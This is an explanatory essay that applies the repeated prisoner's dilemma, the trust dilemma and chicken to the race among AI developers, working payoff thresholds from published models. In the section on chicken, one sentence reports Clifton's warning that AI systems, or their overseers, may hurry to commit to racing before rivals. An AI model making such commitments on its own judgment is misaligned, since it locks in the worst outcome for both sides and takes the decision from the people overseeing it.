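# The iterated prisoner's dilemma and enforcement among competing AI developers

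## The prisoner's dilemma, repetition and enforcement explained

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players gains by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both receive token sentences on a lesser charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, so both confess, and both serve longer than if both had stayed silent. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play the game repeatedly, and each remembers what the other did before.

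Social scientists have long used the prisoner's dilemma to think about arms races, trade barriers and price wars. It may also fit the competition between companies and states that build advanced AI. Each developer may prefer that everyone move slowly enough to make the technology safe, but each may still gain by moving faster than the rest. If so, a promise to go slowly gives developers little reason to do so by itself. They might still keep it because they fear how their rivals would respond to a breach, or because an authority above them would penalise one. The theory of repeated games gives fairly exact conditions under which fear of rivals' responses is enough to make developers keep the promise.

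### One round

Two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. Restraint means developing no faster than an agreed or safe pace, and racing means developing as fast as possible regardless of any agreement. They choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Four letters stand for the payoffs to one developer: T for racing alone, C for mutual restraint, R for mutual racing, and S for restraint while the rival races. (Textbooks usually call these T, R, P and S, in that order.) Larger numbers are better, and the next section explains where the numbers come from.

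| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | A gets C = 2.5, B gets C = 2.5 | A gets S = 0.6, B gets T = 3.2 |
| **A races** | A gets T = 3.2, B gets S = 0.6 | A gets R = 1.0, B gets R = 1.0 |

If A expects B to show restraint, the left-hand column applies, and A gets 2.5 by showing restraint or 3.2 by racing, a gain of 0.7. If A expects B to race, the right-hand column applies, and A gets 0.6 by showing restraint or 1.0 by racing, a gain of 0.4. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it A's dominant choice. B faces the same payoffs, so B races too, and each gets 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had shown restraint.

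An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium in this table. A developer that stopped racing alone would see its payoff fall from 1.0 to 0.6. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either developer could raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by racing. This argument does not depend on malice or on a mistake about the rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised by Steven Kuhn in 2025) notes that each player needs to know only its own payoffs.

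Clifton (2020) calls a developer's two motives for racing "greed" and "fear" in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Greed is T − C, the 0.7 a developer gains by racing against a restrained rival. Fear is R − S, the 0.4 it would lose by holding back against a racing one. If A were certain that B would show restraint, A would have no fear but would still gain 0.7 by racing, so trust alone does not solve a prisoner's dilemma.

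In general, a game is a prisoner's dilemma if T is greater than C, C is greater than R, and R is greater than S. In a single round, only this order matters. The political scientist Robert Axelrod stresses in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that the two sides need not have the same payoffs, or even comparable ones. A state and a company, or a leader and a laggard, can be in a prisoner's dilemma as long as each side's own four payoffs follow that order. For repeated play, Axelrod adds the condition that C must exceed the average of T and S. Otherwise the two sides could do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here the average is 1.9, well below C, which is 2.5.

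### A known last round

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a developer may hold back from racing today because it expects its rival to race tomorrow in response. This threat fails if both sides know when the game will end.

Suppose A and B will play exactly ten rounds and both know it. In round ten there are no later rounds to consider, so the table above applies unchanged and both race. Both can foresee this in round nine. Nothing A does in round nine will change B's choice in round ten, so A has no reason to hold back, and neither does B. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one, so both developers race from the start. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it works as well for a thousand rounds as for ten.

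Cooperation can unravel even if the players don't know exactly when the game will end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Gregory Kavka with observing that a known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough. If both sides know that the game cannot last beyond round fifty, the reasoning that unravels cooperation can start from round fifty. Becker and Cudd's version needs no such limit, only that both sides can work out a stage from which the chance of further play becomes, and stays, too small to outweigh the gain from racing immediately. This version would matter most to AI developers who foresaw a decisive breakthrough. Whether they do is discussed in a later section.

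There is dispute over how seriously to take the argument. It requires each side to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on through many layers. It also requires A to keep believing, even after forty rounds of mutual restraint, that B will race at the next opportunity. In laboratory experiments, people mostly do not play as the argument predicts until the last few rounds. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a small doubt is enough to change the theoretical answer too. If A thinks there is some chance that B simply copies A's last move, restraint can be A's best choice until close to the end.

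The economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) that an arbitrarily small probability of irrational play can support almost any pattern of behaviour in a long finite game, depending on which kind of irrationality the players suspect. These patterns range from a great deal of restraint to hardly any. Real developers could therefore show restraint even if they knew when their competition would end, but this would depend on what each suspected about the other.

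### An uncertain end and the discount factor

Backward induction starts from the last round, so it can't be used if neither side can tell which round that will be. Whether restraint is in a side's interest then depends on how much that side values the outcomes of future rounds.

The discount factor, δ (delta), is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Axelrod gives two reasons why it is less than 1: players value later rewards less than immediate ones, and the relationship may end before the next round. A developer that values the next round's payoff at 90 percent of this round's, and sees a 40 percent chance of a next round, has a δ of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A payoff two rounds away has weight δ², one three rounds away has weight δ³, and so on. One point in every round is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) points in total. That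 is ten points when δ is 0.9 and two when δ is 0.5.

The simplest threat that a developer can make is the grim trigger: show restraint until the rival races, then race forever. Suppose B follows this strategy. If A shows restraint in every round, A receives C each time, for a total of

C/(1 − δ).

If A races now, A receives T once. B races from the next round on, A's best answer to that is to race as well, and A receives R in every later round. The total is

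T + δR/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns this into C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the payoffs above, the threshold for δ is 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 0.32. At a δ of 0.5, permanent restraint is worth 5.0 and cheating is worth 4.2, so A keeps to the agreement. At 0.2, restraint is worth about 3.1 and cheating 3.45, so A cheats. Cheating gains A 0.7 once but loses it 1.5, the difference between C and R, in every later round, so δ does not have to be very high for restraint to be worth more.

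If δ is below 0.32, no strategy can sustain mutual restraint round after round. A can always race, however B punishes it, and a developer that races never receives less than R. The grim trigger already holds A to R forever, so no punishment is harsher. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, where the threshold is one half. The only equilibrium below that value is for both players to defect in every round, but there are many others once δ reaches it.

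The threshold of 0.32 depends on these payoffs and can change a lot. If racing alone were worth 6.0 instead of 3.2, because the winner of an AI race captured a much larger prize, the threshold would rise to 3.5 divided by 5.0, or 0.7. As T grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1, and no realistic degree of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. Slow detection also makes cooperation harder. It lowers δ, because a round lasts as long as a developer can race before its rival notices and responds. A later section covers this problem.

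### Tit for tat

A player using a grim trigger never forgives, which makes the strategy dangerous wherever a false alarm is possible. Tit for tat is milder. The player shows restraint in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. Each round of racing by the rival brings one round of retaliation, and the player returns to restraint one round after the rival does.

The milder punishment opens up another way to cheat. Against a grim trigger, a developer that has raced once may as well go on racing. Against tit for tat it can race once, accept one bad round as the price of forgiveness, and then carry on as before. Over the two rounds in question this yields T + δS, against C + δC for steady restraint. From the third round on the two paths are identical, so restraint is the better choice when

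δ ≥ (T − C)/(C − S).

Here that is 0.7 divided by 1.9, or about 0.37. The same condition applies to a developer that races in every other round. If a developer raced forever, its rival would race from the second round on, as under the grim trigger, so the condition of 0.32 applies as well. Tit for tat deters cheating only when δ meets both conditions, and with these payoffs 0.37 is the stricter one.

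The two thresholds differ only slightly, but the developer with a δ of 0.36 would keep an agreement backed by a grim trigger and cheat on one backed by tit for tat.

Another weakness of tit for tat is that punishing a breach can leave the punisher worse off. Suppose both developers use it and A races once, perhaps by mistake. In the next round B retaliates while A, copying B's earlier restraint, holds back. A then retaliates in turn, and the two keep alternating between T and S, each averaging 1.9 a round instead of 2.5. B could prevent this by letting the first breach pass, and would gain by doing so whenever δ is above 0.37. So whenever the threat of retaliation is strong enough to deter A, B would rather not carry it out.

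An equilibrium is "subgame perfect" if every player would still want to follow its strategy after any history of play, including a breach. Two grim triggers meet this condition when δ is at least 0.32, because neither side gains by being the only one to stop racing. Tit for tat generally does not meet it.

### The folk theorem and its limit

These two strategies are special cases of a much broader result, called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. James Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) supplied the version that fits the prisoner's dilemma most directly. If an outcome gives every player more than they would get in some equilibrium of the single round, and the players are patient enough, that outcome can arise as an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game. The proof uses a generalised grim trigger, in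 which the players keep to the plan until someone departs from it and then revert forever to that single-round equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Maskin showed that patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. This always holds for two players, but for three or more their proof needs a technical condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment. A threat isn't credible if the punisher would rather not act on it, so, in the paper's words, "it must also be in the interest of the punishers to punish."

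For two developers with the payoffs above, the two theorems apply to the same outcomes. The worst B can do to A is race, which leaves A with 1.0, the same payoff A gets from mutual racing. The stronger theorem matters in games where mutual racing is so damaging that neither side would want to carry it out as a punishment.

The folk theorem shows that patience makes restraint possible, but it does not predict restraint. Mutual racing in every round remains an equilibrium at every value of δ, because if B is going to race no matter what, A's restraint lowers A's payoff by 0.4 in each round and brings no later gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for any fraction from zero to one, there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate in that fraction of rounds. Which equilibrium two developers reach depends on what each expects of the other, and the theorem does not explain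 where those expectations come from.

### The RAND game and Axelrod's tournaments

In early 1950, before the repeated game had a name, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, to play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times in a row. Flood and Dresher worked at the RAND Corporation, an American institute for research on military strategy. In a recollection that Econlib (2013) reprinted, the economist Barkley Rosser says that Williams tried to cooperate first and Alchian took a long time to reciprocate. The two eventually cooperated, but their cooperation broke down just before the end.

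The story is second-hand and concerns a single pair of players, so it proves little about how people behave in general. The mathematician John Nash's comments on the experiment are of more lasting value. He objected that a hundred linked rounds do not test what is rational in a single round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash also distinguished games of fixed length from games of uncertain length, described the strategy now called the grim trigger, and noted that it is an equilibrium when the end is uncertain. He added that nobody could be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves.

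Three decades later, Axelrod ran the game as a tournament between computer programs. Game theorists from five disciplines submitted fourteen strategies, and Axelrod matched each of them against every other and against a program that moved at random. The winner was tit for tat, the simplest entry, written by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries, and sixty-two arrived from six countries, many from people trying to improve on the winner. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again and won again.

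Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, forgiving as soon as the other side cooperates, and being easy to understand. In the first tournament, the eight highest-ranking programs were the eight that never defected first. Tit for tat cannot outscore the opponent it is facing, because it defects only in response to a defection. It won on total points by sustaining long runs of cooperation with many partners, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

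The tournaments showed that reciprocity can do well against a varied field with no authority in charge, but not that tit for tat is the best strategy. Axelrod proved in the same book that no strategy is best against all rivals when the future matters enough. For example, the best reply to a player that always defects is to always defect, while the best reply to a grim trigger is to never defect.

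Later work suggests that tit for tat's original victories depended more on their setting than they first appeared to. Other researchers staged anniversary tournaments in 2004 and 2005, and tit for tat finished fourteenth out of fifty in the one closest to Axelrod's design. In 2015, Rapoport and colleagues found that two other entries from Axelrod's first tournament finished well ahead of tit for tat when the field was divided into groups and the group winners met in a final. The payoffs also matter. Axelrod used 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, C, R and S, which by the formulas above require a δ of 0.5 for the grim trigger and 0.67 for tit for tat. The payoffs in the AI table favor restraint much more than Axelrod's do.

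The tournaments also had conditions that may not hold among AI developers. Each program had accurate information about its opponent's last move, and none could put another out of the game. Axelrod lists uncertainty about the other side's last move among the things the basic model leaves out.

### The trust dilemma and chicken

Two other games look much like the prisoner's dilemma from outside and differ from it only in the order of the four payoffs, so a contest in which both sides would rather avoid a race may not be a prisoner's dilemma.

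| Game | Order of payoffs | Greed (T − C) | Fear (R − S) | Equilibria of a single round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > C > R > S | positive | positive | both race |
| Trust dilemma | C highest, S lowest, T and R between | negative | positive | both show restraint, or both race |
| Chicken | T > C > S > R | positive | negative | one races and the other holds back |

In the trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt, restraint is the best reply to restraint and racing is the best reply to racing. The older name, stag hunt, comes from a fable about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The table of AI payoffs would become a trust dilemma if T fell below 2.5, for instance because a developer that won by cutting corners would have to live with an unsafe system. Even then, each developer might race for fear that the other would. How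 much trust a developer needs depends on the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses 4 for C, 3 for T, 3 for R and 0 for S, and with these values a player should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 75% likely to cooperate.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head straight for each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. The AI payoffs would make a game of chicken if mutual racing were worth less than 0.6, because a developer would then rather let its rival win than have both race. A developer that fears its rival will race would therefore have reason to hold back. But each side would also gain by convincing the other that it will race regardless, because the other's best reply is to hold back. Clifton warns that AI systems, or the people who oversee them, may hurry to make such commitments before their rivals do. If both commit, both race, which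 is the worst outcome for each.

With enough patience, a repeated prisoner's dilemma can become a trust dilemma. Suppose two developers each choose once, at the outset, between the grim trigger and racing forever, with a δ of 0.5. If both choose the grim trigger, each earns 5.0. A developer that races against a grim trigger earns 4.2, while its rival, exploited once and racing from then on, earns 1.6. If both race throughout, each earns 2.0. These totals have the order of a trust dilemma. Patience has removed the incentive to exploit a cooperating rival (greed) but not the risk of being exploited (fear). On these figures, the grim trigger is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival has more than a one-in-three chance of choosing it too.

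### Self-enforcing agreements and outside enforcement

So far, each developer has faced retaliation only from the other. Axelrod deliberately set up the problem this way, ruling out enforceable commitments and any means of changing the other player's payoffs. An agreement that survives under those rules is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because of how the others would respond to a breach. Under outside enforcement, a body with power over the parties changes the payoffs in the table by imposing penalties.

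A regulator could fine every developer that races, whatever its rival does. A fine above 0.7, in the same units as the payoffs, makes racing alone worth less than 2.5 and mutual racing worth less than 0.3. Restraint is then the better choice whether or not the rival races, even in a single round and for a developer that cares nothing about the future. The fine has to be larger if the regulator may miss the offence, and must exceed 1.4 if the chance of detection is 50%.

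The effect of a smaller penalty depends on its size. An expected fine of 0.5 reduces the payoff from racing alone to 2.7 and the payoff from mutual racing to 0.5. This turns the game into chicken, and each developer would then race if it expected the other to obey. An expected fine of 0.3 leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma but lowers the grim-trigger threshold from 0.32 to 0.18, so even a weak regulator can make it easier for rivals to restrain each other.

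Whether an outside authority can enforce cooperation depends on who the developers are. A government can inspect, fine or close the companies under it, if it chooses to. States have no government above them, so any agreement between them ultimately has to be self-enforcing, even when a treaty sets up inspectors or a court. Two companies under different governments are more like states, because no single authority can penalise both. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that cooperation could not develop without a central power, and Axelrod wrote partly to show that under some conditions it can.

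Both kinds of enforcement need monitoring, which is any way of learning whether a party is keeping to the agreement. Neither a regulator nor a rival can punish racing that it never discovers. Self-enforcing agreements also need early detection, because a rival that learns of the racing too late may be unable to undo the advantage. A regulator with power over the winner can still penalize it afterwards, unless winning has put the developer beyond the regulator's reach.

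## The case that racing is each developer's best choice

On one view of AI competition, a developer should race whatever its rivals do. The prize for building the most advanced AI first is very large, and nearly all of it goes to the winner. A catastrophe would harm every developer, whichever of them caused it. So a developer that slows down alone gives up the prize and removes only part of the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of this view, describes it as the claim that the pace of AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.)

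This view depends partly on what developers believe they would gain by winning. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI companies, treats these companies as rational actors who believe that the winner of the race to AGI will decide humanity's fate. That belief would affect their choices even if it were false.

### Building the payoffs from prize, risk and cost

The payoffs of 3.2, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.6 in the previous section come from a model by the economist Li Gan in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Two countries each decide whether to pause their most advanced AI work or race. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of gaining control. If only one races, it gains control.

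The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. A catastrophe wipes out both the survival value and the prize. Racing costs 0.8 and holding back costs 0.2, and a country pays this cost whatever happens. Each payoff is therefore

(chance of no catastrophe) × (survival value + expected prize) − cost.

| One side's position | Chance of no catastrophe | Survival value + expected prize | Cost | Payoff |
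|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone (T) | 0.8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Mutual restraint (C) | 0.9 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.2 | 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Mutual racing (R) | 0.6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Holds back while the rival races (S) | 0.8 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

If the rival holds back, a country that races gains the other half of the prize, which is worth 2, or 1.6 after allowing for the 20% chance of catastrophe. It loses 0.3 because racing adds 10 percentage points to the risk of losing the 3 it would have expected anyway, and its costs rise by 0.6. The net gain is 0.7.

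Now suppose the rival races. If the country races too, it gains an even chance of the prize, worth 1.2 after allowing for the 40% risk of catastrophe. It loses 0.2 because it is less likely to survive, and again pays 0.6 more, for a net gain of 0.4. Holding back would lower the risk to 20%, but the risk would fall to 10% only if the rival held back too.

Gan presents these numbers as examples and writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Changing the numbers can change the conclusion. With everything else unchanged, racing is the better choice against a restrained rival only if the prize is worth more than 2, and against a racing rival only if it is worth more than about 2.7. If the prize were worth less than 2, each country would do better to hold back whatever the other did. Companies compete for profits and influence more than for strategic control, so the payoffs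 in a contest between two companies could be quite different from those in a contest between their governments.

### An early model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out an early formal version of the argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much of its capability to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left over wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how much safety the winner chose.

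Suppose every team knows how capable the others are and cares only about winning safely itself. The leader then takes only as much safety as its lead over the runner-up allows. If it took more, the runner-up could take less and overtake it. For example, suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and complete safety would subtract 1 from it. With two teams, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%. With five teams, the average lead is one sixth and the average chance of disaster is about 83%. Adding teams raises the risk because it tends to shrink the lead.

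Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams in this example knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each would choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster would be 50% instead of 67%. A team that can't tell how close the race is gains less from cutting safety to the minimum. This result concerns information about capability, not monitoring of an agreement. The teams in this model have no agreement to keep and no later chance to respond, so, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*, questions of observation and coordination over time do not arise.

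### Newer models

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed and raises the chance that AGI brings disaster when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for a firm, but firms race anyway.

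Wioletta Dziuda explained this second result to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." But the model also gives some support to restraint, because a firm that could convincingly commit to moving more cautiously would lead its competitors to slow down too. In the simple prisoner's dilemma, a rival would keep racing even if a developer had committed to hold back.

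The finance scholar David Tan takes the argument about shared catastrophe furthest. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares the developer that deploys AGI first with the one that comes second. Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the AI is safe, D the cost of ruin and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the leader expects

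πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower expects

−(1 − π)D.

The cost of ruin is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a developer compares them. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, ruin costs 300 and deployment costs 10. The leader then expects −110 and the follower −150, so a developer does better to deploy even though it expects a loss. With these numbers, the same holds for any prize worth between 20 and 320. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and doubling the cost of ruin would raise its upper limit to 620.

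Tan adds that a developer may believe its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If it put its own chance of success at 60% and its rival's at 50%, preventing the rival from winning would be worth an extra 30 in this example. Tan calls this extra value the "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. This reasoning gives the developers most worried about catastrophe the strongest motive to race, and two rivals can each believe that their own AI would be safer.

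The cancellation assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and that one developer's waiting does not reduce the danger. In Gan's formula, this would mean that one country racing is as dangerous as two. If the risk were 40% in both cases, S would fall to 0.4, and a country facing a racing rival would gain 0.6 by racing, up from 0.4. But T would fall to 2.2, below C, so neither country would gain by being the first to race. Tan's argument is therefore better at explaining why developers would keep racing than why they would start.

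Tan acknowledges that the model starts with the race already under way. RAND researchers modelled the earlier choice of whether to accelerate. They expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration, but according to Tan they also find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

The computer scientist Ali Dasdan showed in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) that the single-round argument for racing works for any number of developers. Conversely, if identical developers would all prefer universal restraint but universal racing is the only equilibrium, racing must be the better choice for each, whatever the others do.

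Dasdan argues informally that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. If competitors hold back, a developer that accelerates could capture the whole market. If they accelerate, a developer that holds back could become obsolete. Dasdan argues that even a likely winner could prefer universal restraint, because a catastrophe would harm the winner too, nobody knows in advance who will win, and rivals may soon copy or rediscover whatever the winner built. As an example of the last point, Dasdan cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models in early 2025 suggested that technical advances can spread quickly to other developers.

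That last point also weakens the case for racing, because a developer has less reason to hurry if the prize spreads to others. The case for racing requires a prize that is both large and hard to share. If the country that held back in Gan's model still received a quarter of the prize, T would fall to 2.4 and S would rise to 1.4. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

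Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their systems rely on similar technology. But competition may also lead firms to wait too long, hoping to learn from their rivals' experiments without having to run their own.

### Whether firms would fear their own destruction

A company may race even though a catastrophe would destroy it, along with its owners and staff, because it may count only its own losses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in which a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and neither firm gives any weight to the other harm it does. A firm worth a trillion dollars would then treat the end of the world as a loss of a trillion dollars. In this model, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low enough. Fudenberg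 and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms cared at all about losses to the rest of society.

Gan's formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer cares only about the prize, so that survival for its own sake is worth 0 instead of 1. The four payoffs become 2.4 for racing alone, 1.6 for mutual restraint, 0.4 for mutual racing and −0.2 for holding back alone. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, and racing now gains the developer 0.8 against a restrained rival and 0.6 against a racing one, both more than before. But if survival were worth more than 3, a developer would do better to hold back when its rival raced. So the objection has some force if the people running a company value their own lives and everyone else's enough, and can act on this despite what investors want.

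It has less force for harms that the company would survive. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling quickly, while the cost of checking its work depends on scarce human time. As the gap widens, it becomes "privately rational" for firms to deploy AI systems that nobody has properly checked, because the firms keep the gains and spread the risk across society. A firm could have this incentive even without a close rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem as a market failure: companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are delayed, widely spread or hard to trace to their source.

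### What developers say about their incentives

In January 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies described their position in similar terms at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. According to the Forum's transcript, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could adjust, but that it "would require some coordination." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he wished there were five to ten years before AI surpassed people at everything, instead of the one or two that might remain. Asked why Anthropic didn't slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach.

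Amodei was much more hopeful about companies. Amodei said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the two could work it out. On this account, restraint is difficult mainly because of rivalry between states.

The companies also face commercial pressure. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in each of the previous two years, to about $10 billion in 2025, and linked this growth to the capability of its models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Connor Martin, reports that in September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations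 of more than a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell that month after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. But companies do not always yield to commercial pressure. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety concerns would delay the company's share offering.

Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. In Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim reached the same conclusion about Davos, writing that the executives would all prefer to slow down but that none would do so alone. Public statements are weak evidence of what a company would do, and even at face value these are consistent with more than one game. They suggest that the executives prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing and would rather race than fall behind, but they do not show that either company would race if its rivals had actually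 stopped, which a prisoner's dilemma requires. When an interviewer in another Davos session asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country joined it, he answered, "I think so."

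## The case that the obstacle is mistrust

Hassabis favored a pause if every rival joined, and Amodei agreed, saying, "I would prefer that." Fudenberg and Koh infer from these answers in *Racing to Ruin* that each company would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. A developer with that preference is not in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player in that game does better by defecting even when the others cooperate.

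Several writers think that states, companies or both face a trust dilemma, in which each races only because it expects the other to. They argue that racing is too dangerous to be worth doing against a rival that is holding back. If they are right, nobody needs to change the developers' incentives, but each developer needs a good enough reason to believe that the other will hold back.

### The risk at which the game changes

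In Gan's example from the previous section, a country that races alone runs a 20% risk of catastrophe and gets a T of 3.2, compared with a C of 2.5 for mutual restraint. Suppose the lone racer's risk is higher and everything else stays the same. A lone racer has 5 at stake, so each extra percentage point of risk lowers T by 0.05 and leaves C unchanged. T and C are equal at a risk of 34%. Above that, racing is no longer the best reply to restraint, and the game becomes a trust dilemma.

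Just past the threshold, holding back is still a gamble. At 35%, a country gains only 0.05 by matching a restrained rival, but loses 0.55 by holding back while the rival races. In a trust dilemma, restraint is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will hold back is at least

(R − S) / ((R − S) + (C − T)).

Here that is 0.55 divided by 0.60, or about 92%. The table applies the same formula to other levels of risk.

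| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | T | C | R | S | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | no level is enough (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 35% | 40% | 2.45 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 92% |
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 35% | 60% | 2.45 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | none (restraint is always better) |

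The last row shows a second threshold. With the lone racer's risk at 35%, S is 0.45, and R falls below S once the risk from both racing exceeds about 58%. A country then does better to hold back no matter what its rival does, so trust no longer matters.

The 34% threshold depends on the size of the prize. It would be 20% if strategic control were worth 2 instead of 4, and about 45% if it were worth 10. However large the prize, the threshold stays below 55%, because Gan's formula assumes that mutual restraint leaves each country an even chance of winning later. That assumption fits a pause better than a permanent ban. If restraint meant that nobody ever won the prize, C would be only 0.7, and the lone racer's risk would have to exceed 70% before restraint became the better choice.

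Companies that care only about the prize, and place no value on survival for its own sake, would reach a trust dilemma at 40% instead of 34%. Their indifference to everyone else's losses raises the threshold only slightly.

Gan chose the risks in the example to describe the stakes as governments perceive them. They are lower than the risks in Gan's simulation of AI development, which are 2.3% if both countries keep to a three-year pause and 80% if both race from the start. With the simulation's figures, mutual racing would be worth −0.2, and a country would rather let its rival race alone than join in. The game would be chicken if the lone racer's risk were below about 29%. Above that, restraint would be better whatever the rival did. So the same formula can produce a prisoner's dilemma, a trust dilemma, chicken or no dilemma at all, depending on risks that nobody has been able to measure.

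### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) studies a simpler version of the problem. Two developers each decide whether to let AI systems design better AI systems, which would then design better ones still. A developer that starts this process gains 1 and inflicts an expected damage of d on both developers. If neither starts, both get 0.

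Suppose first that the risks add up, so that two such processes do twice the damage of one. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when d is between 0.5 and 1. When d is lower, both developers are better off if both go ahead. When d is higher, a developer loses more than it gains by going ahead, so neither should go ahead.

Now suppose that a second process adds no risk to the first, perhaps because such a process either always ends in disaster or never does. The game is then never a prisoner's dilemma. If d is below 1, both developers prefer that both go ahead. If d is above 1, they are in a trust dilemma.

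Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. If the second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for d between 0.67 and 1 and a trust dilemma for d between 1 and 2. Above 2, each developer should hold back whatever the other does. The claim that mistrust is the obstacle therefore depends on some overlap between the two developers' risks, because this model has no trust dilemma when the risks are completely separate, as they might be for unrelated accidents.

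Conitzer compares the trust dilemma to a house shared by two tenants who both like candles. The house may be so flammable that a single candle would burn it down. Neither tenant would light a candle if living there alone, but if the neighbour's candles are already burning, a tenant is no safer for not lighting any. Conitzer finds it strange that anyone would end up here, since not lighting candles seems the natural starting point. The best explanation Conitzer can offer is habit. The tenants used to light tiny candles, which did no harm, and each still expects the other to light candles now that only large ones are for sale. AI developers may likewise have learned to expect racing from each other while their systems were weak.

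### *The Manhattan Trap*

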